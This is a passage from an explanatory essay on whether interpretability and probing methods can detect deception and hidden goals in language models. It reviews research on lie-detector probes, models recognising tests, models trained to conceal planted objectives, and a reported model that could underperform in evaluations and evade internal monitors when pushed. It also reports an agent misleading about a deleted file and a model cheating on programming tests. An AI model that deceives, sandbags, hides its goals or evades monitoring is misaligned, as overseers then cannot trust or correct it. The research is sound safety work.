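The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a large language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler label-free methods failed in the same way.

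In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the film. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. A third experiment avoided that explanation by never stating Alice's opinion of the text. Instead, the prompt described her as disliking capitalism and therefore always giving the wrong answer about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the same wrong answers as Alice about companies and were mostly right about everything else. The two simpler methods, however, usually got the companies right too.

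Characters such as Alice are a bigger problem for this search than irrelevant words such as "banana". A model that predicts text by many kinds of people probably benefits from representing what they believe. Each person's beliefs may be roughly consistent, so a search for consistent beliefs could find a character's instead of the model's own. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that contrast-consistent search and another method of reading a model's beliefs from its activations both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

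These results don't refute Lewis, because he required a belief to be a state that fits nearly everything people know about belief, including how beliefs combine with desires to produce action. The letter z would fail that test, and so would Alice's opinion if it had no effect on what the model does when it isn't imitating her. But to check this, researchers would have to know what the model is trying to do, which again requires interpreting its behaviour.

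### Near-perfect scores on doubtful labels

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a study of linear probes trained with labels to detect strategic deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced one of their probes. The probe reads layer 22 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and was trained on paired examples with instructions to be honest or deceptive.

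Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their method on situations unlike the training examples. These included role-playing scenarios and a test in which the model acts as a stock-trading program and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) calls their reported detection near-perfect.

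Bilal Chughtai, who worked on that study, also co-wrote *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In that paper, Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to show that such a detector works because, for several reasons, researchers can't confidently label a model's replies as strategic deception.

Some deception is a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators but probably has no view about what they will think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the two kinds of deception apart, a researcher has to change the situation, as Batson did. If a dog whines at the door to be let out and play, the researcher could see whether it stops once its owner is obviously sceptical.

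A model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty in AI models, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described itself snapping to attention and hiding its adrenaline, as if it were writing a thriller. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, as a novelist does when she writes a liar's dialogue without deceiving her readers.

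Instructions can even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim under ordinary questioning. By contrast, models playing MASK characters nearly always gave their real identity when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was honest, even though it was false and looked like a lie.

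The same reply can support more than one of these readings. In an early version of another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. It may have been following the order to give a letter while refusing to help, or it may have been trying to deceive him but unable to avoid revealing it.

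Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to the way people infer beliefs and desires from actions. An observer who knows two of these can often work out the third. With an animal, she can be fairly sure of some desires, such as hunger, and can use them to infer a good deal about its beliefs. With a language model, she may know neither the beliefs nor the goals, so she is in the same position as someone trying to tell Ana from Beth by their choices. If the model only converses, she also has few actions to compare with its words.

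### Lies, misleading truths and the 2026 results

Researchers can make the task easier by looking only for lies, meaning statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. They still have to establish what the model believes, and they will miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models reliably deceive without stating anything false. For example, an agent that has deleted a file could answer a question about it by describing its strict rules against deletion.

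Recent tests of probes have given mixed results. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that probes trained on replies in varied styles worked almost perfectly on styles they had not seen, so they must detect more than a particular way of writing. Their average AUROC was 0.979 on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on a 27-billion-parameter one. But the models were deceiving on instruction, and the paper leaves open whether the results apply to a model that deceives for its own reasons. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes on replies by characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures with role play. It also notes that some supposed deception probes had been trained to detect lies instead.

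In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie. Two were activation probes, one used the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs, and one was another AI system that judged the model's written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to believe the opposite of what they said. The three that relied on activations or probabilities became much less accurate, while the judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of the judge's advantage arose because Cooney had also used written reasoning to verify what the 13 models believed.

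The drop may occur because deception has no single internal signature. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. A direction fitted to lies told on request could then miss other lies, even if it separates its training examples well.

### What a dead salmon can teach about probes

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon that seemed to respond to the pictures. The mistake was to test many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 voxels that contain no real signal and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 1,000, she should expect about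 ten false positives.

Something similar happens with artificial networks. Researchers have found that probes and other methods can produce plausible results for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They often compare a probe's accuracy with guessing, which doesn't reveal this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing it with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on randomised networks. The researcher keeps the network's structure, replaces its weights with random numbers and fits a new probe. She repeats this many times and calculates:

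P-value = (1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, the P-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this control to BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat the control only in the middle layers. In another small model, probes for the locations of places beat the control in the final layers. In that case, the researchers randomised only the later processing and kept the numbers the model had learned for each token.

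Probes do surprisingly well on random networks because the text contains so much information. "Dreadful" and "delightful" enter the network as different numbers and usually stay different after random mixing, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. Comparing a trained model with a random network helps to separate what the model has computed from what was already in its input. If a probe does no better on a trained layer than on a random network, the layer may still contain the information, but the probe's success is poor evidence that the model computed it.

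Anyone who builds a deception probe should compare it with one trained on a random network, especially if the training examples contain instructions to lie. If both do equally well, they are probably detecting the wording. A probe that does better may still be detecting something other than the model's own deception. For example, a trained model may compute that a character in a story is lying, and a probe that detects this could easily beat probes on random networks without detecting any attempt to deceive the user. Similarly, better statistics stop brain-imaging researchers from finding false signs of activity in a dead salmon, but they don't show what a response in a living brain means.

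### Models that recognise a test

If the labels can't come from instructions, researchers might take them from how a model behaves when it has a chance to deceive. But a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models can recognise this.

Smith and colleagues found signs of this in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed it sets of instructions and asked what job their writer most likely had. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK scenarios, but rarely for instructions written by real users. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion, so a model might not consider whether a scenario is real unless asked.

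Batson's colleagues faced a similar problem with Janet's notes, and took great care to convince students that nobody would know if they refused to meet her. An AI researcher has to make a test equally convincing to a model that may have been trained on many descriptions of how people test models. If the model behaves honestly only because it has recognised the test, the label "honest" won't describe how it behaves elsewhere. A probe trained on that label could learn to detect signs of a test.

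### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is a kind of testimony. It is better in one respect than Ana's explanation of her gift, because a model often needs its written steps to solve a hard problem, while Ana explains herself afterwards. Smith and colleagues note that current models are much less capable without these steps, and that the most sophisticated known examples of AI deception rely on them. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, a researcher can usually label the reply "deceptive" with confidence.

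She can't be as confident in the label "honest" when the reasoning contains no such plan, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. If she relies on that reasoning for her labels, she will label an answer honest whenever the model deceives without writing down its plan. A probe that detected those deceptions would be scored as wrong, just as the classifier that was right about all 100 donors was scored as wrong on the 15 who had deceived themselves.

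This evidence is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

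OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. But instructions to evade can't explain the whole decline, because the company's standard tests also showed a decrease, according to a more detailed OpenAI document quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

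Future models may not write their reasoning in words at all. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Probes are an obvious candidate, because researchers can apply them to a model's activations whether or not it writes anything down. But if researchers train a probe on models that reveal their plans in writing, they will still need examples of unwritten deception to test whether the probe works on models that don't reveal their plans.

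## Testing methods on AI models trained to have a known goal

Researchers can create their own examples of hidden goals. They train a language model to pursue a goal of their choosing, train it not to reveal that goal, and test whether a method can find it. Nobody could do the same to Ana. The label for a *planted goal* comes from the training, not from the model's self-report.

### A search for a planted goal

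In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's replies during training. They did this with documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to identify it, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

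One method that worked was to inspect the model's internals with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting these features. Marks and colleagues also used methods that need only the model's output, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it might reveal there what it had learned to hide as an assistant.

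The experiment showed that people can find a planted objective, but four teams and one model are too few to compare methods.

### Whether looking inside beats asking questions

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents about it, and used either milder or stronger training to stop the models confessing. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

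With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. In this tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of text, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also relied only on what the target wrote.

Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered the investigator's success rate by about four percentage points compared with ordinary chat. But the success of the best questioning tools also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. When the models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger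 training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These scores depend on both what each tool could detect and how well the investigator used it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might get more from the same features. In another case, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The features prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers confirmed the bias.

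In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a planted rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite facts that their rule did not use. The last group resembles donors who give to be admired but say they give out of concern.

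An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest:

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Model explains truthfully | Model gives no explanation | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model says when prompted to explain | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best method using internals | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, examining their internals worked no better than asking them. It worked better when they explained themselves falsely or not at all, but in those two groups its advantage over seeing the decisions alone was only about four or five points. Each figure in the table is uncertain by about two points.

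The successful methods used *gradients*, which estimate how much the model's answer would change if a given fact changed slightly. Other methods, including one based on sparse autoencoders, helped little or not at all. Zhong and colleagues found out why several of them did poorly by analysing the scores that each method gave to facts. For the logit lens, which turns activations into words, 47% of the variation in scores depended on which fact was being scored, and only 2% on whether that fact mattered to the decision. For the best gradient method, the figures were 3% and 56%. A network can represent a car's colour without using it, so a method that detects the colour may reveal nothing about why the model's answer was yes.

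A researcher could also discover what matters to a model by changing one fact at a time and asking it again, much as Batson changed the situation to find out why people help. Zhong and colleagues prevented this by giving the investigator a fixed, random set of decisions. The gradient method's advantage was about ten points when the investigator saw only three decisions, and it shrank as the investigator saw more. So the internal evidence was most useful as a substitute for behaviour the investigator hadn't seen.

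A third approach improves self-report by training models to report behaviours they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses this approach and reports better results on AuditBench's models than any earlier method, whether it used internals or questioning. The tested models had different behaviours from the ones used in training, so the method did not simply memorise answers. But training still required models whose behaviour researchers already knew, as premise 3 of the correlation argument requires.

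### What the training label guarantees

Researchers label a model's goal according to how they trained it, much as Hein and colleagues labelled their volunteers by group, so they still have to check that the training instilled that goal.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the training had worked by putting each model through 50 situations designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. Before being trained not to confess, the models also often admitted to their behaviours, which the researchers took as further evidence. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed the planted rule in more than 95% of test cases. Behaviour and self-report therefore still support the labels given to these models.

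These checks are much better than any we have for human volunteers. A researcher can restart a model for each test, try as many situations as she likes, and discard any model that didn't acquire the intended goal.

However, the checks mostly show that a model behaves in a certain way, not that it has a goal. Many of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, could be habits. In one description, the model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, but a model could learn to steer conversations towards intimacy without wanting anything. The researchers also trained their models to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so any such desire might belong to that character.

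To test for the goal, a researcher would have to change what the model believes, for example by convincing it that the user will never read its next reply. A model that writes warmly to make the user attached would then have no reason to be warm, but a model that does it out of habit would probably continue. Even if the warmth disappeared, the model might have wanted the attachment for the sake of something else, such as a high score from a grader. Like Ana's gift, the trained behaviour doesn't show which desire is ultimate.

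### Goals that nobody planted

Auditors ultimately want to find goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, but planted goals may be easier to detect. *Fine-tuning* is extra training on a chosen set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. In 33 models, the difference revealed the subject even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that such traces are artificially strong because normal training mixes many subjects and aims.

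Szablewski and colleagues tested how much it matters which method is used to train a quirk into a model. They gave each of several small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk in several ways, adjusting the training until the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. Then they used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and had an AI investigator work out the quirk from the oracle's answers.

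This succeeded on average 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the quirk, 16.3% for models that acquired it by imitating another model's replies, and 10.8% for models whose quirk was mixed into their ordinary training data, the most realistic of the methods. Some models were therefore harder to interpret than others that behaved similarly. These models had only about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and their quirks were not serious misbehaviour, so the percentages may not apply to large models with dangerous goals. Even so, a method's success on one kind of planted goal is weak evidence that it will succeed on others.

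The strongest results in the study also generally required a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted. An auditor looking for an accidental goal may not have one, because nobody knows whether or when the goal appeared.

A goal may also be inactive when the auditor looks. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep secrets, such as a particular word, and then tried to recover the secrets from the models' internals. A model asked directly for its secret could refuse without internally retrieving it, which left nothing for the method to find. Someone scanning Ana would have a similar problem if her wish for admiration had led her to plan the gift last week but played no part while she filled in the form.

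Researchers have little reason to trust a method to find unknown goals if it can't find one they know is there. If it does find planted goals, it still needs testing on goals planted in other ways, preferably ways that resemble ordinary training. Researchers can't test it directly on accidental goals until they have identified a few using other evidence.

### Inserting a concept

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs, and check whether its answers change accordingly. This shows whether an internal state affects what the model says, which a probe alone cannot do. The simplest way is to add a pattern:

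new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can notice their own internal states by inserting patterns into their activations. To get a pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations when other words replaced "bread". If there were just two activations, they might be (5, 2) for bread and (3, 2) on average for the other words, which gives a pattern of (2, 0). Inserting this pattern at strength 2 adds 4 to the first activation and nothing to the second.

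Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report detecting a thought before it wrote the word for the injected concept, and then name the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have inferred the concept from what it had already written.

Claude Opus 4.1, then among Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20% of trials. That figure is for the layer and strength that worked best, so it may slightly overstate the model's ability. The model sometimes denied noticing anything even though the concept had obviously influenced its answer. For example, after Lindsey inserted "ocean", it remarked that the ocean remained calm.

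The controls make lucky guessing unlikely:

- With nothing inserted, the model never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Its true rate of false alarms is therefore probably below about 3%.
- Inserting concepts did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was normally "no", so the patterns were not just making it more agreeable.
- Random patterns led it to report a thought in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much stronger than the concept patterns.
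- When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. It was therefore not claiming to detect a thought merely to have an excuse to mention the word.

Lindsey could judge whether the model's answers were right only because each pattern came from a known word. When the model claimed to notice something after Lindsey inserted a random pattern, it named things such as mirrors or Pennsylvania, and nobody could tell whether it was right. The experiment avoids one part of the correlation argument because it shows that the internal state causes the report and doesn't just accompany it, but the pattern's name still comes from language that people already understand.

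Noticing a concept is also different from knowing a motive. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to motives by asking a model about its intentions. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its report depended on its internal state, so it wasn't pure invention, but it was wrong about the cause, since Lindsey had written the word. Ana could be similarly wrong about what caused her gift.

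### Which internal states a model can report

Wes Gurnee and colleagues investigated what separates states that a model can report from those it can't. They published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026, according to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, calculates how a small change in activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to find patterns that make the model more likely to use a word across contexts.

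They then split each concept's activation pattern into a part made up of these word-related patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. To see which part mattered for reports, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they swapped the pattern for its choice, say soccer, with the pattern for another sport, say rugby:

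| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The patterns found by the lens | 88% |
| Word-related part of the concept's pattern | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept's pattern | 5% |

The researchers made the swaps equally large, so the first part's greater effect was not due to a bigger swap. When they stopped the remainder from later affecting the word-related part, even the 5% disappeared. So in these tests, a model could report a concept only through a small part of its internal activity.

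The rest of the activity can still affect what the model does. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a passage set in the past, it used the past tense, but "past" was not among the lens's top results. The word appeared there when they asked when the events took place. The model used the information both times but was ready to name it only when the question required it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have been in a similar position.

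Questioning and the lens may therefore both miss a goal that influences a model from outside the reportable part. Some goals do show up in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and found words such as "reward" and "bias". In another model, trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". These words could be useful leads, but the researchers already knew what each model had learned. Someone who didn't would have to work out whether "reward" reflected a goal or only a topic the model was processing.

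The lens also gets its labels in a new way. It labels a pattern with the words that the pattern tends to make the model produce, instead of learning from examples that someone has marked "soccer" or "reward". This link is causal, not just a correlation, but the label still comes from the model's verbal behaviour. If a model consistently used "concern" for a desire for praise, the lens would apparently label the desire "concern" too.

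Other researchers train systems to describe activations in whole sentences, rewarding them when a second system can reconstruct the activations from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the details of such descriptions can be trusted. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a fluent copy containing one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description might therefore correctly identify when a model decided to flatter a user but be wrong about why.

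### Several explanations of one network

Even with every number in a network and complete freedom to change them, researchers may find more than one explanation that works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network that had only two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. At least two recipes give that result:

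- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The recipes always agree on the answer, but they reach it through different steps:

| A | B | First recipe: A or B | First recipe: A and B | Second recipe: A and not B | Second recipe: B and not A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

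A researcher can test whether a network uses a particular recipe by guessing which neurons hold a step such as "A or B", setting them as if that step had come out differently, and checking whether the output changes as it should under that recipe. Méloux and colleagues tested two recipes this way. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the neurons.

They also started from the network instead of a recipe, removing neurons and connections in every possible combination. They found 85 smaller networks that still computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000.

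The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the second approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger but also learns many more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would dominate.

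So a causal test of a motive can't support one reading until the researcher has tested its rivals. Suppose she changes a pattern in a simulation of Ana's brain, and the effects are just what they should be if the pattern were a desire for the stranger's recovery. She would still have to rule out an equally good reading of the same brain in which a desire for pleasure plays that role.

Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that a researcher should reject an explanation just because it needs one more neuron than another. They think a stricter causal standard could help. Researchers would have to account for every state of the network and show that any part their explanation leaves out makes no difference. That would count against an explanation that fits a few neurons and ignores others that do the same job. They also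 suggest testing an explanation against several criteria. They haven't shown that either proposal would leave only one explanation, and they accept that there may not always be a single one, as Lewis did for a person's beliefs and desires.

Behaviour can sometimes show which of two explanations is right. If a model might be flattering users either to please them or to please a grader, a researcher can convince it that nobody will grade its reply and see whether the flattery stops. No such test can separate the XOR recipes, because they give the same answer as each other for all four possible inputs. Ana and Beth would also make the same choices in every situation, so researchers could tell them apart only by using a stricter standard for what counts as a good explanation of their brains.
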